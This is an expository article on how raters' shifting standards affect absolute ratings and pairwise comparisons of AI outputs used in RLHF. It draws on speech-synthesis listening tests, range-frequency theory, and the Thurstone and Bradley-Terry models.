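# Pairwise comparisons versus absolute ratings when raters' standards move

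## Ratings, comparisons and a rater's standard

People who train or test a learning system often need human judgments of its outputs. A rater usually either scores one output on a scale or picks the better of two. The choice of format matters most when the work goes on for weeks or months, because the raters change along with the system. Suppose a team is training a language model to summarize news articles. In the first week, a rater gives a summary 4 out of 5. By the tenth week, the model has improved and the rater has read hundreds of better summaries. The team puts the old summary back in the queue, and the rater gives it 3. The summary is unchanged, so the lower score must come from a change in the rater.

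One proposed remedy for shifting standards is to ask raters which of two summaries is better instead of asking them to score each one. The reasoning is that a rater who has become stricter will be stricter with both. Whether this works depends on what changes when a rater becomes stricter.

### Two formats

A *rating* is a score given to one output on an absolute scale, such as 0 to 100 or 1 to 5. The 1-to-5 version is often called a Likert-type scale. In a five-point example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a 5 goes to an answer that is "correct, clear, and notably helpful", a 3 to an acceptable but unremarkable answer, and a 1 to an answer that is incorrect or unhelpful. Raters must still decide how helpful an answer has to be to count as "notably helpful". A rater could follow the same instructions in good faith in week one and week ten and give different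 scores to the same answer.

A *comparison*, or pairwise comparison, is a judgment of which of two outputs is better. In language-model work, the two are normally answers to the same prompt. Some interfaces also let raters say how much better one output is. Lambert describes a five-point version that runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". The result looks like a rating because it is a whole number from 1 to 5, but it applies to the pair and gives neither output a score of its own.

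Developers can also derive comparisons from ratings. They collect scores for several answers to a prompt and pair the highest-scoring answer with a lower-scoring one, as the UltraFeedback team did for its widely used dataset. The resulting data have the form of comparisons, even if nobody looked at the two answers together. If the scores came from different weeks, a change in the rater's strictness could have decided the winner. This risk depends on how the rater made the judgment, which can't be determined from the file format.

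The deeper difference between the formats is what the rater measures the output against. In *How do judges in Comparative Judgement exercises make their judgements?*, a study of exam marking, Leech and Chambers (2022) say that relative decisions compare things with each other, while absolute decisions compare things with targets or standards. The rater usually doesn't have the target in front of them. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that feedback on a single item lacks any grounding, so the burden of staying consistent falls on the person giving it. In a comparison, the other output supplies the reference point, and the task's designer can control what that output is.

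### A simple model of a rating

*Latent quality* (*q*) is the value of an output, which a rater perceives with some noise. Researchers cannot observe *q* directly, so they infer it from the rater's score or choice. The *standard* (*s*) is the level of quality that a rater requires for a given score.

Exam boards have worked with standards in this sense for decades. *Monitoring and investigating comparability*, a paper on British examinations, describes a procedure in which examiners fix in their minds the standard they would expect of a typical candidate at a grade boundary. They then judge scripts one at a time, deciding whether each is at, above or below that boundary. The standard exists only in the examiner's head, and nothing in the procedure itself would reveal that it had moved.

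The simplest way to put the two quantities together is

rating = *q* − *s* + noise

Suppose the old summary has a latent quality *q* of 7, and the rater's standard *s* is 3 in week one. Ignoring noise, the rating is *q* − *s* = 4. By week ten, *s* has risen to 4 and the rating has dropped to 3, while *q* is still 7. The rating depends only on the difference between *q* and *s*, so their particular values are arbitrary. Because a score of *k* requires a quality of *s* + *k*, a one-point rise in *s* means that a 2 and a 4 each require one more point of quality.

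The noise term covers whatever varies from one judgment to the next without a lasting direction, such as a lapse of attention or a hasty reading. Averaging over many ratings shrinks this noise but doesn't remove the effect of a rise in *s*, which pushes every score in the same direction.

This makes it hard to tell from average scores whether a system is improving. If the average stays at 4 for ten weeks, the model may have stayed the same, or it may have improved a great deal while the raters' standard rose by the same amount. The ratings alone cannot show which happened, because they depend only on the difference between *q* and *s*.

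The equation is crude. Real scales have whole numbers and ends, so an output far above the standard gets a 5 and cannot go higher. The equation also puts the whole change in the rater into *s*, though raters can change in other ways. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) use a similar model for a website where visitors see two chatbot answers and may reject both. Each visitor perceives a quality in each answer and has a threshold that an answer must reach to be acceptable. Chen, Zheng and Zhu count two changes as getting pickier. The visitor's threshold can rise, or the visitor can read more closely and spot more flaws, which lowers the perceived quality of the same answer. In the equation above, closer reading is interchangeable with a higher *s* only if it lowers every output's rating by the same amount. It may not, because a careful reader will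 mark down a sloppy summary more than a clean one.

### Where the judgments go: reward models and RLHF

Human judgments of this kind matter for AI development largely because developers use them in training. *Reinforcement learning* trains a system by trial and error, making behaviour that earns a high reward more likely. In a video game the score can serve as the reward, but no formula gives the quality of a summary, and having people reward every output by hand would take constant effort and slow the training. Developers therefore train a *reward model*, which takes an output and returns a number meant to reflect how good people would find it. For language models, the input is a prompt together with a response, and the reward model is usually itself a language model, altered to produce a single number instead of text. If the human judgments are comparisons, training adjusts the reward model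 so that it tends to give the preferred response the higher number. If they are ratings, training can adjust it so that its number is close to the rater's score. The trained reward model can then score outputs that no human has read.

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) trains a system on a reward derived from human judgments. Lambert breaks it into three steps. Developers start with a language model that can already follow a user's request. They then collect human judgments of its responses and train a reward model on those judgments. Finally, they have the language model write many responses to a range of prompts, score these with the reward model, and use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring responses more likely. Human raters take part only in the second step, but if their judgments are consistently skewed, the reward model can learn the skew, and the third step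 then trains the language model to produce responses that fit it.

In production, developers rarely do RLHF just once, with one batch of judgments. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an ongoing process in which developers keep updating the preference data and the reward model. The data also arrive in instalments. According to Lambert, a typical contract with a data vendor might deliver weekly batches over six weeks, with the early weeks spent on calibration. He also mentions that Meta collected the data for Llama 2 in 14 stages.

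A single training set can easily contain judgments that the same people made weeks apart, often of outputs from successively better models. Suppose those judgments are ratings and the raters' standard rose by one point in between. An early response rated 4 and a late response rated 3 may then be equally good, but a reward model trained on the raw scores would learn to add a point for whatever distinguishes the early response.

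### The claim

The case for comparisons is that a change in the rater's standard, *s*, alters ratings but not the choice between two outputs seen together. The rater holds both outputs to the same standard, so it cancels out of the difference between them. In week ten the rater may think less of both the old summary and the one next to it than before, but will still prefer the same one.

The argument for comparisons is much older than RLHF. In *Rank ordering and paired comparisons*, Bramley and Oates (2010) write that judges' personal standards "cancel out" when they compare pieces of work. They call this the method's main theoretical attraction for anyone trying to hold examination standards constant, and they credit it to a 1978 paper by the psychometrician David Andrich. In their example, a severe judge thinks two pieces of work both deserve a grade B and a lenient judge thinks both deserve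 an A, but the two judges can still agree on which piece is better.

That illustration concerns two people on one day. In the claim here, the lenient judge is a rater in week one and the severe judge is the same rater in week ten. The algebra is the same, but the psychology might differ. After ten weeks of reading summaries, a rater may have learned to look for different things, and one who now cares more about accuracy and less about polish could reverse an earlier choice without having become stricter overall. Chen and colleagues appropriately qualify their prediction for raters over time. They argue that choosing between two answers side by side needs no reference held in mind, so a drifting reference should leave the choice *largely* unchanged.

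The claim applies only to two outputs "seen together", meaning that one rater judges both under one standard. It does not cover a winner worked out afterwards from two separate scores. It also doesn't establish whether either output is any good, since a rater can pick the better of two terrible summaries as easily as the better of two excellent ones.

### Agreement, stability and accuracy

Discussions of whether human judgments are "reliable" tend to run together three properties that can come apart.

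*Agreement* means that different raters give the same judgment of the same outputs. *Stability* means that one rater gives the same judgment of the same outputs at different times. *Accuracy* means that the judgments track true quality, which is how good the summary actually is. True quality differs from *q*, which is only the quality the rater perceives. A fluent summary that misreports the article can have a high *q* for a rater who never checks it against the source.

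Raters can agree with one another even as their standards move. Suppose ten raters work on the summarization project, all reading the same steadily improving output. In week one all ten give the old summary a 4, and in week ten all ten give it a 3. A check of agreement between raters would find perfect agreement both times and miss the shift. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) makes a related point about raters who work under sustained stress. It is a hypothesis paper with no data of its own, but its statistical reasoning applies here too. Changes in the raters that are independent and centred on a stable judgment behave like extra noise, which a larger dataset dilutes, but changes that persist in one direction survive averaging, and quality control based on agreement does not remove them.

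Conversely, the severe and the lenient judge may disagree about every grade for twenty years while neither judge's standard shifts. Neither agreement nor stability guarantees accuracy. If every rater on the project always prefers the longer summary, their comparisons will show excellent agreement and stability but will be wrong whenever the shorter summary is better. Bramley and Oates similarly distinguish whether examination results replicate with different judges from whether those results support accurate conclusions about what candidates know and can do.

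The claim about comparisons is that a rater whose standard has moved will still make the same choice. A study of whether raters agree more often on comparisons than on ratings would not settle this. A direct test would have the same rater judge the same outputs on two dates, in both formats. Ordinary RLHF data seldom allow even a rough version of that test after the fact. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that the datasets open to outside analysis often record when a judgment was made but do not reliably record who made it.

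## How rating standards move as outputs improve

The summarization example assumed that raters become stricter as they see better work. Experiments in which people trained a virtual dog or scored synthetic voices give good reason to believe this. But most of them compare separate groups that were given different outputs, so they are better evidence of how context affects a score than of how one rater's standards change over ten weeks.

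### Training a virtual dog

In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017), paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk trained a virtual dog to cross a grid to a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green squares. A "bad" dog walked straight through the green, an "alright" dog avoided the green but took a detour, and a "good" dog took the shortest permitted route. After every step, the participant gave feedback on a slider from −50 to 50. Its labels included praise and treats on the positive side, scolding and a mild electric shock on the negative side, and "Do Nothing" at zero.

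Each participant watched the dog make three runs, which the researchers had scripted. On the first two, the dog was bad for one group, alright for another and good for the rest. On the third, every dog took the alright route. Participants knew from the start which kind of dog they had, and had seen examples of all three behaviors. The researchers then looked at the feedback for the first step of the third run, which was the same step for everybody.

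Participants gave that step mean feedback of 9.8 after bad behavior, −18.3 after alright behavior and −10.8 after good behavior. The medians were further apart, at 24, −23.5 and −18. The typical participant rewarded the step after watching a bad dog but punished it after watching an alright or good one. Individuals varied a lot, with a standard deviation of more than 20 points in every group.

Only the "bad" condition differed significantly from the others. On average, people with a good dog gave milder feedback than people with an alright dog, although the gap could easily be due to chance. If people's standards had simply tracked how well the dog had been doing, those with a good dog should have been the harshest. It is safe to conclude only that people tend to reward a mediocre step when it improves on what came before and to punish it when it doesn't.

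It is less clear that the participants changed *s*, the quality they required for a given score. They were acting as trainers, and a trainer can use praise to steer the learner. MacGlashan and colleagues describe a strategy of praising a flawed action while it is still an improvement, then punishing it once the learner can do better. They built a learning rule called COACH around feedback of this kind. Someone following that strategy could change their feedback on the detour without changing their opinion of it. The effect might be weaker in raters who score summaries out of 5, because they are supposed to be assessing the summaries. But the trainer's motive makes no difference to a system that learns from the raw numbers, because the same step still earns a reward from one person and a punishment from another.

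### Old voices beside new ones

Speech synthesis is a closer parallel to rating summaries, because the listeners judge finished outputs and aren't teaching anyone. The usual measure is the *mean opinion score* (MOS), the average of the scores listeners give to samples they hear one at a time, commonly on a scale from 1 to 5. The Blizzard Challenge, a competition that began in 2005 and has teams build voices from shared data, publishes its samples and ratings, so researchers can play an old voice to new listeners.

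Le Maguer, King and Harte (2022), in *Back to the Future*, took the best representative of each older synthesis technology from the 2013 competition, added four systems built with modern neural networks, and ran a large new test of how natural the voices sounded. The 2013 systems scored a full point lower than they had originally. Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, note that the old systems kept their order, but that a statistically significant difference between two of them disappeared in the new test, as if the better voices had pushed the older systems' scores closer together.

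The lost point has two obvious explanations. Listeners in 2022 had years of exposure to talking devices and may have arrived with higher expectations, or hearing the modern voices during the test may have made the old ones seem worse. The second effect almost certainly accounts for some of the loss. According to *Innovative Research Sheds Light on Limitations of Popular Evaluation Metric*, an announcement from ADAPT, the research center where two of the three researchers work, the team's later journal paper reports four experiments in which the presence of both better and worse systems affected scores.

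A larger test from about the same time had a similar result. In *How do Voices from Past Speech Synthesis Challenges Compare Today?*, Cooper and Yamagishi (2021) tested 187 systems together, counting recordings of human speakers as systems. The systems came from competitions held between 2008 and 2020 and from an open-source toolkit. Each of 304 listeners heard one sample from every system. Within each competition, the new average scores correlated with the original ones at 0.91 or above (1 would be a perfect match), so systems that had outscored their contemporaries the first time generally did so again.

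The scores themselves were less stable. The typical gap between a system's old and new score (the root mean squared error) was 0.33 points for the 2008 competition, 0.76 for 2011 and 0.49 for 2013. The 2013 figure is about half of what the selected 2013 systems lost when Le Maguer and colleagues played them beside modern ones. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different listeners and different selections of voices. Still, if the passage of time alone had lowered the old voices' scores, they should have fallen about equally in both tests.

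### Zooming in on the best systems

In their 2023 study, Cooper and Yamagishi deliberately varied which systems listeners heard together. They ranked the 187 systems by their scores in the 2021 test and ran four new tests, each with roughly the top half of the systems from the previous test. No listener could take part in more than one test, so those who heard only the best 11 systems had not heard the other 176 during the experiment.

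| Systems in the test | Listeners | Largest fall from the 2021 score |
|---|---|---|
| 93 | 64 | 1.05 |
| 46 | 64 | 1.11 |
| 23 | 48 | 0.89 |
| 11 | 24 | 1.28 |

The system whose score fell by 1.28 points came from the 2011 Blizzard Challenge. Its average dropped from 4.12 in the 2021 test, slightly better than "good" on the listeners' scale, to about 2.8 in the new test, slightly worse than "fair". No sample from the top 11 systems received a 1, the score for "very bad", in the 2021 test, but many did in the new one.

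Cooper and Yamagishi attribute this to *range-equalizing bias*, the tendency of raters to spread their scores over the whole scale regardless of the items' quality. They cite an earlier review of listening tests that compares the effect to a rubber ruler. Even tests that include fixed reference samples are susceptible to it.

Ratings fell the most for systems near the bottom of their test, while several of the best systems gained a little. The largest gain, 0.15 points, went to recordings of a professional audiobook reader. The equation from the previous section, rating = *q* − *s* + noise, fits this pattern poorly because a rise in *s* lowers every rating by the same amount. These listeners seem to have greatly raised the quality they required for low and middling scores, but to have raised it very little, if at all, for a 5.

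Stretching the scale also has a benefit. When the outputs are all good, a rater who uses the whole scale can express differences that would otherwise be lost between a 4 and a 5. Among the 11 systems, the 2021 test found a significant difference in only two of the 55 pairs, while the test restricted to those systems found one in 25. The ranking also changed considerably, with a rank correlation of only 0.31 between the two tests. But the two pairs that differed significantly in 2021 kept their order, so the changes in order were all between systems that had not differed significantly in the first test.

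This kind of zooming in can happen without anyone planning it. Cooper and Yamagishi give the example of Tacotron 2, a neural speech synthesizer whose developers reported a score of 4.53 in 2018. It scored 4.20 in a 2020 study and 3.01 in a 2022 study. The studies differed in their listeners, sentences, training data and even their rating scales, so the decline alone proves nothing. But we would expect such a decline if researchers kept replacing outdated systems in their tests with better ones.

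Speech researchers have drawn a practical rule from results like these. *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech* (Cooper, Le Maguer and colleagues, 2025) tells reviewers that mean opinion scores from different papers or separate listening tests cannot be meaningfully compared. To claim an improvement over an older system, researchers should play speech from both systems to the same listeners in the same test. A team that plots its raters' average score week by week breaks this rule, because each week's batch is in effect a separate test with different outputs.

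### Range-frequency theory

The psychologist Allen Parducci proposed *range-frequency theory* in 1965 to explain such effects. It treats a rating as a compromise between an item's place in the range of items seen and its rank among them. For example, an item in the middle of the range can have a low rank if most of the others are better, and the theory predicts a rating between those that its place in the range and its rank would each suggest.

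*Being paid relatively well most of the time*, a study of how satisfied people are with payments, gives the formula as

J = wR + (1 − w)F

J is the judgment, from 0 for the lowest possible rating to 1 for the highest. R is the item's position in the range. With *q* for its quality, and q_min and q_max for the worst and best qualities in the set,

R = (q − q_min) / (q_max − q_min)

F depends on rank alone. If the set has N items and the item comes r-th, counting up from the worst,

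F = (r − 1) / (N − 1)

The weight w sets how much the range counts relative to the rank, from rank alone at w = 0 to range alone at w = 1. *theories of contextual judgement*, a set of notes on this literature, puts w at about 0.5 based on the experimental evidence.

In week one, the rater sees the old news summary, which has a quality of 7, alongside four others with qualities 1, 3, 5 and 9. Its range value is (7 − 1)/(9 − 1) = 0.75. It ranks fourth from the bottom of the five, so its frequency value is (4 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.75. Since both values are 0.75, J is also 0.75. If a 1-to-5 scale divides the distance from 0 to 1 evenly, the rating is 1 + 4 × 0.75 = 4.

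By week ten, the model has become more dependable, and the qualities are 1, 7, 7.5, 8 and 9. The worst and best are unchanged since week one, so the old summary still has a range value of 0.75. But it now ranks second from the bottom, which gives it a frequency value of 1/4 = 0.25. With w = 0.5, J falls to 0.5 and the rating to 3. The same summary gets a lower rating because good summaries have become common.

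In the example, the quality needed for a rating of 3 rose from 5 in week one to 7 in week ten, while the quality needed for a rating of 5 stayed at 9. The formula produces this uneven stretching, which also appeared in the listening tests.

Now suppose the model stops failing, and the five summaries have qualities of 7, 7.5, 8, 8.5 and 9. The old summary is at the bottom of the range and last in rank, so R and F are both zero and the predicted rating is 1. Something like this must have happened to the voices that received their first 1s. The effect in the listening test was milder than the formula predicts, since the lowest system still averaged about 2.8. That may be partly because listeners rated individual samples, and a weak system has some good ones. Listeners may also have compared the samples with voices they knew from elsewhere.

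*Adaptation-level theory*, an older account that *Context Effects in the Judgment of Visual Relative-Frequency* attributes to Helson, makes a different prediction. Under this theory, people perceive an item by its distance from an internal reference point, set by the average of the items around it. This is essentially the equation *q* − *s*, with *s* equal to the average quality seen. In the summarization example, the average rises from 5 to 6.5, so every summary should lose 1.5 points, including the best one. Cooper and Yamagishi's results fit this poorly, because their best systems kept their scores or gained slightly. A five-point scale can hide some movement at the top, but range-frequency theory explains the pattern more naturally.

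### A change in the score or a change in perception

Neither the dog experiment nor the listening tests can show whether context changed how good an output seemed or only the number people gave it. A change in perceived quality *q* could also affect which of two outputs a rater picks as better, while a change in only the number need not, because the rater can choose without assigning numbers.

There is some evidence that raters' standards can move without changing their underlying judgment of what they are rating. *Never … Often?* (Strueder, Miller and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2002 experiment by Wänke that asked students how often they went to the movies. Some students believed that the survey was about city residents, who go less often, and others that it was about fellow students, who go more often. This belief changed their answers on a verbal scale, but not when they had to give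 a number of visits. The comparison group affected how students translated their idea of how often they went into a word like "often", but not the idea itself.

Strueder and colleagues found a related pattern in their first study, in which 455 students answered questions about habits such as flossing and eating red meat. The students gave a rating on a seven-point scale, a numerical estimate, and a judgment of how they compared with peers, average people, experts' advice and their own past. The comparisons helped predict the ratings even after the researchers accounted for the numerical estimates. A second study suggested that people relied on a general impression of how they measured up rather than working through exact figures. These are reports about one's own habits, and the quality of a summary has no obvious equivalent to a count of movie visits, but both tasks involve turning a private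 estimate into a point on a scale.

It would be rash to assume that *q* stays fixed while only *s* moves. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, a 2025 conference abstract, reports that people draw the boundary of "blue" differently when blue items become more or less frequent, much as range-frequency theory predicts. In a further experiment, participants judged only how similar colors were, without naming any category. One group saw equal numbers of colors from two categories, while the other saw 90 percent from one category. The two groups perceived the similarities differently, so context had apparently affected more than the label. However, colors are far simpler than summaries, and a change in perceived similarity need not reverse anyone's preference.

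### Whether any judgment is absolute

Because ratings depend this heavily on the other items, there may be no such thing as an absolute rating. The psychologist Donald Laming took this position in a 2004 book, writing that "there is no absolute judgment. All judgments are comparisons of one thing with another". His evidence came largely from simple perceptual tasks. For example, when people put numbers on the loudness of a series of tones, their estimate for one tone depends on the tone before it.

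*Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement* (2022), a paper on exam marking, treats an absolute judgment as a comparison with something the judge supplies from memory. On this view, a rater who gives a summary 3 out of 5 might be comparing it with the previous summary, a half-remembered good one or a vague sense of what the model can usually do. If so, raters' standards will almost inevitably move as outputs improve, because raters will remember better ones.

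The 2022 critique objects to how advocates of comparative marking use Laming. They often assert that psychology has shown people to be better at comparisons than at absolute judgments, but they rarely cite anything beyond Laming and Louis Thurstone, the psychologist who developed the mathematics of paired comparisons in the 1920s. According to the critique, the supporting evidence "has not been presented". Advocates also tend to omit Laming's qualification that such comparisons are "little better than ordinal", meaning that people can put things in order but can say little about the distances between them. Much of his book is about how unreliable human judgment is in either form, and he argued elsewhere that exams should stick to questions with objectively markable answers. His work gives a reason to distrust ratings, but it is weak support for the accuracy of comparisons.

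Cooper and Yamagishi conclude that listeners adjust to the set of systems they hear but keep some sense of absolute quality. In their data, listeners who heard only the top systems used the whole scale but gave many more high scores than low ones, even though they had not heard the poor systems that would have made the rest sound good. Cooper and Yamagishi see this as a sign of the long-term memories assumed by many models of how people identify tones. In these models, people match each tone against remembered loudness levels, which would give them something close to a fixed scale.

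That conclusion is plausible, but skewed scores are weak evidence for it. Listeners would have spread their scores evenly only if they judged purely by rank. Range-frequency theory predicts a skew even if listeners have no absolute sense of quality, as long as the items bunch near the top of their range. The payments study applies this reasoning to wages. If people judge a payment partly by its place in the range, a set with many high payments and a few low ones gets higher ratings on average. Some bunching near the top is likely in Cooper and Yamagishi's data too, because five of their top 11 systems were human speakers.

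Laming's defenders could also say that the listeners were comparing the samples with human voices they hear every day. The disagreement is then partly about words, because a comparison with a reference that never changes would behave just like an absolute judgment. In practice, the stability of ratings depends on how steady the remembered reference is. For speech it may be fairly steady, because everyone knows what a person sounds like. Raters of summaries have no perfect example that is as familiar, so their reference may depend more on the model's recent outputs.

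### Tired raters and different raters

A falling average score alone doesn't show that raters' standards have moved, because raters also get tired. Earlier studies had found that people training an agent give less and less feedback as it learns, and MacGlashan and colleagues point out that fatigue would explain this just as well as a change in expectations. They therefore looked for feedback that changed from positive to negative, since a tired trainer might stop praising the dog but would be unlikely to start scolding it. All the groups had also watched the same number of runs before the step on which they were compared, which helps rule out fatigue.

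Fatigue is harder to rule out with summaries, because nobody knows in advance whether it will raise or lower scores. A tired rater could skim past errors and become more generous, or lose patience and become harsher. Comparing scores from different times of day provides a partial check. If the old summary gets a 3 late in the afternoon but a 4 the next morning, tiredness is the better explanation. If it has received a 3 at every hour since the model improved, a higher standard is more likely.

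Turnover among raters can produce the same decline. If a lenient rater leaves the summarization project in week five and a severe one takes over, the old summary's average score drops even though neither rater's standards have changed. Recording who gave each score would reveal this.

This problem is serious in the listening tests because every test used new people. Large groups even out individual differences in severity, but not differences between populations. The 304 listeners in the 2021 test were native speakers of Japanese, and those in the 2023 tests were native speakers of English, so some of the reported falls could reflect differences in how the two groups use the scale. In 2021, Cooper and Yamagishi defended their choice of listeners by citing very strong correlations between Japanese and English listeners' scores. A strong correlation means that the two groups order the voices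 similarly, but it would be just as strong if one group always scored a point lower.

Within the 2023 study, the system that lost 1.28 points in the test of 11 systems had lost 0.89 in the test of 23. Both groups of listeners were native English speakers, so the difference of 0.39 points cannot come from the change of language. It is much smaller than the headline figure and comes from groups of only 48 and 24 people, but it is in the direction expected from range-equalizing bias.

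No rater in these experiments scored the same item both before and after the surrounding outputs improved. Range-frequency theory allows for either a large or a small change in the scores given by someone who has been on a project since the first week, depending on which outputs they still count as part of the set. If they remember the early failures clearly, those failures set the bottom of the range, and the old summary keeps much of its score. If they have forgotten them, the old summary may be the worst output they remember, and its score could fall as far as the voices' scores did in the smallest listening test.

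## Why a shared shift cancels in a comparison

A *shared shift* is a change of standard that affects both outputs in a pair equally. It should change both ratings but not the choice between the outputs. Explaining why requires a model of how a rater chooses, and the usual starting point is Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927).

### Thurstone's law

Thurstone started from the observation that someone who compares the same two handwriting samples on several occasions won't always prefer the same one. The impression a sample makes must therefore vary around some typical value. He chose the neutral name "discriminal process" for this impression because his reasoning did not depend on what happens in the mind or brain.

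With *q* for latent quality, the rater's impression of output A is

XA = qA + nA

where nA is noise that differs from one look to the next. The noise follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σA. The impression of output B has the same form. Thurstone did not claim to have discovered that impressions are normal. Nobody can observe them directly, so he spaced out the scale of quality in whatever way gave them that shape.

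The rater picks A when XA is greater than XB, which is to say when the difference XA − XB is positive. That difference also follows a normal distribution. Its mean is qA − qB, and its variance is σA² + σB² − 2rσAσB, where r is the correlation between the two noise terms. The probability of a positive difference is therefore

P(A beats B) = Φ((qA − qB) / √(σA² + σB² − 2rσAσB))

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. If the outputs are equally good, z is 0 and the probability is one half.

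This is the law of comparative judgment in its general form, which has too many unknowns to be usable. Thurstone listed five cases with progressively stronger assumptions. In the simplest, Case V, the noise is equally large for every item and uncorrelated within a pair, so the formula reduces to

P(A beats B) = Φ((qA − qB) / (√2σ))

Suppose A has a quality of 3, B has a quality of 2, and σ is 1. The difference in quality divided by √2 is about 0.71, and Φ(0.71) is about 0.76, so the rater picks A about 76 percent of the time. Researchers normally use the formula in reverse. They observe that A wins 76 percent of its comparisons with B and infer that A is one unit better.

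Thurstone recommended Case V only for "rather coarse scaling", but he seems to have used it more often than any other case, according to *Paired comparison methods* (Bramley, 2007), a review of the technique's use in British exam research.

### The Bradley-Terry model

The *Bradley-Terry model* is a close relative of Case V and has a simpler formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(qA − qB)))

Ernst Zermelo first published the Bradley-Terry model in 1928 in work on chess, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, according to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023).

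The models differ in the shape of the noise. In Thurstone's model, the difference between the two impressions follows a normal distribution, while in the Bradley-Terry model it follows a logistic distribution, which is also bell-shaped but has slightly heavier tails. Hamilton and colleagues describe one way to motivate each model. If an impression is the average of a great many small sensations, it will be roughly normal, which leads to Thurstone's model, whereas taking the strongest of those sensations leads to the Bradley-Terry model.

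The choice between the two curves rarely matters, because they differ by less than one percentage point everywhere once their units are matched. In the example above, the Bradley-Terry formula gives A a 73 percent chance instead of 76, mostly because its unit of quality is a different size. *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021), which describes statistical software for paired-comparison data, lists easier computation and nearly identical estimates among its reasons for using the Bradley-Terry family.

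In the Bradley-Terry model, the logarithm of the odds that A beats B is the difference in their quality, qA − qB, so gaps in quality add up. If A is one unit better than B and B is one unit better than C, then A is two units better than C, even if nobody has compared A with C. A team can therefore put all three outputs on one scale even if the A–B comparisons come from week one and the B–C comparisons from week ten, as long as the rater's standard doesn't affect either set.

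### Where the standard enters a rating

Neither formula contains the standard *s*. A rater can decide which output is better without deciding whether either deserves a 4. Giving a rating takes an extra step, which Andrich (1994), in *Rasch sensitivity and Thurstone insensitivity to graded responses*, sets out in a description of Thurstone's model for graded responses. The rater forms the same kind of impression as before, but then sorts it into a category. The boundaries between categories are *thresholds*. If the thresholds are at 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5, for example, an impression between 2.5 and 3.5 earns a 3. The probability that an output gets a rating of *k* or higher is

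P(rating ≥ k) = Φ((q − tk) / σ)

where tk is the threshold for a *k*. In this model, a rater whose standard rises by one point has moved every threshold up by one. The table shows what happens to outputs A and B.

| | Before | After the standard rises by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds for a 2, 3, 4 and 5 | 1.5, 2.5, 3.5, 4.5 | 2.5, 3.5, 4.5, 5.5 |
| Rating of A (quality 3), ignoring noise | 3 | 2 |
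| Rating of B (quality 2), ignoring noise | 2 | 1 |
| Chance that A gets a 3 or higher, with noise | 69% | 31% |
| Chance that the rater picks A over B | 76% | 76% |

Thresholds can also move by different amounts, as they seemed to in the listening tests. The model can represent this by raising the lower thresholds and keeping the top one fixed. The comparison is still unaffected, because its formula contains no thresholds.

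A stricter rater might instead see less merit in everything, so that the impressions themselves change. Thurstone noted that someone who looks at two handwriting samples "in a mood slightly more generous and tolerant than ordinarily" may see more excellence than usual in both. He treated this effect as part of the correlation r between the two noise terms.

David Andrich gave it a term of its own in the 1978 paper that exam researchers credit with the cancellation argument, *Relationships Between the Thurstone and Rasch Approaches to Item Scaling*. Using *s* for the rater's severity, the impression of A becomes qA − s + nA, and the difference between the two impressions is

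(qA − s + nA) − (qB − s + nB) = (qA − qB) + (nA − nB)

The rater's severity cancels out, and Thurstone's approach gives the same result. Suppose the rater's mood varies between occasions with a standard deviation of 1, in addition to ordinary noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each impression then has a variance of 2, and the shared mood creates a correlation of 0.5 between the two impressions. The variance of their difference is 2 + 2 − (2 × 0.5 × 2) = 2, the same as if the rater's mood never changed.

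The comparison task eliminates severity "experimentally", as Andrich puts it, so nobody has to estimate *s* or assume anything about how it varies. This also holds when one rater's severity changes over time, because the new value of *s* cancels too.

### Removing the standard from ratings

Comparisons are not the only way to get rid of *s*. Andrich's paper is about attitude statements, which people can either compare in pairs or agree and disagree with one at a time. He points out that someone responding to a single statement is in effect comparing it with their own position. Similarly, a rater who passes or fails a single output is comparing it with a standard, which takes the place of the second output in the Bradley-Terry formula:

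P(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(q − s)))

This has the form of the *Rasch model*, a standard tool in educational testing. It fits Laming's view that every judgment is a comparison. On this account, ratings are weak because the rater compares each output with a standard that can move.

The Rasch model can also be used to remove *s* afterwards. Suppose a rater with a standard of 2.5 passes or fails A and B separately. The rater passes one and fails the other about 53 percent of the time, and A is the one that passes in 73 percent of those cases. If the standard rises to 3.5, split verdicts fall to about 42 percent, but A still passes in 73 percent of them, the same percentage that the Bradley-Terry formula gives for a direct comparison.

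An analyst can sometimes get from ratings what comparisons provide automatically. But cases where both outputs pass or both fail don't show which is better. The analyst must also know which ratings came from the same rater under the same standard, which is impossible if the dataset doesn't identify raters. In a comparison, the same rater judges both outputs under the same standard, so the analyst doesn't need to match ratings afterward.

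In *Relationships between the Thurstone, Coombs, and Rasch approaches to item scaling*, Jansen (1984) disagrees with Andrich, arguing that Thurstone's model is not the true paired-comparison counterpart of Rasch's. This does not affect the subtraction above, because *s* cancels whenever it is the same for both impressions.

### Shifts that are not simple subtractions

So far, a stricter rater has taken the same number of points off both impressions, but the result holds for any change in strictness that keeps higher impressions higher. Suppose the change turns every impression X into f(X), where f is any strictly increasing function. Then f(XA) is greater than f(XB) exactly when XA is greater than XB. Each choice stays the same, so the probability of choosing A does too.

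*Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (2018) uses this idea to study reviewers who score items on very different personal scales. It assumes that each reviewer's score is some unknown, strictly increasing function of an item's true value. The scores can be distorted almost beyond recognition, but each reviewer's ranking remains correct. (The paper's setting has no noise, so a reviewer never misjudges the order.)

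Hamilton and colleagues give an example with noise, although they present it for a different purpose. They derive the Bradley-Terry formula from impressions that follow a Gumbel distribution, and again from impressions that follow a Fréchet distribution. Exponentiating a Gumbel impression produces a Fréchet impression. This stretches high impressions far more than low ones but doesn't change the probability that A beats B.

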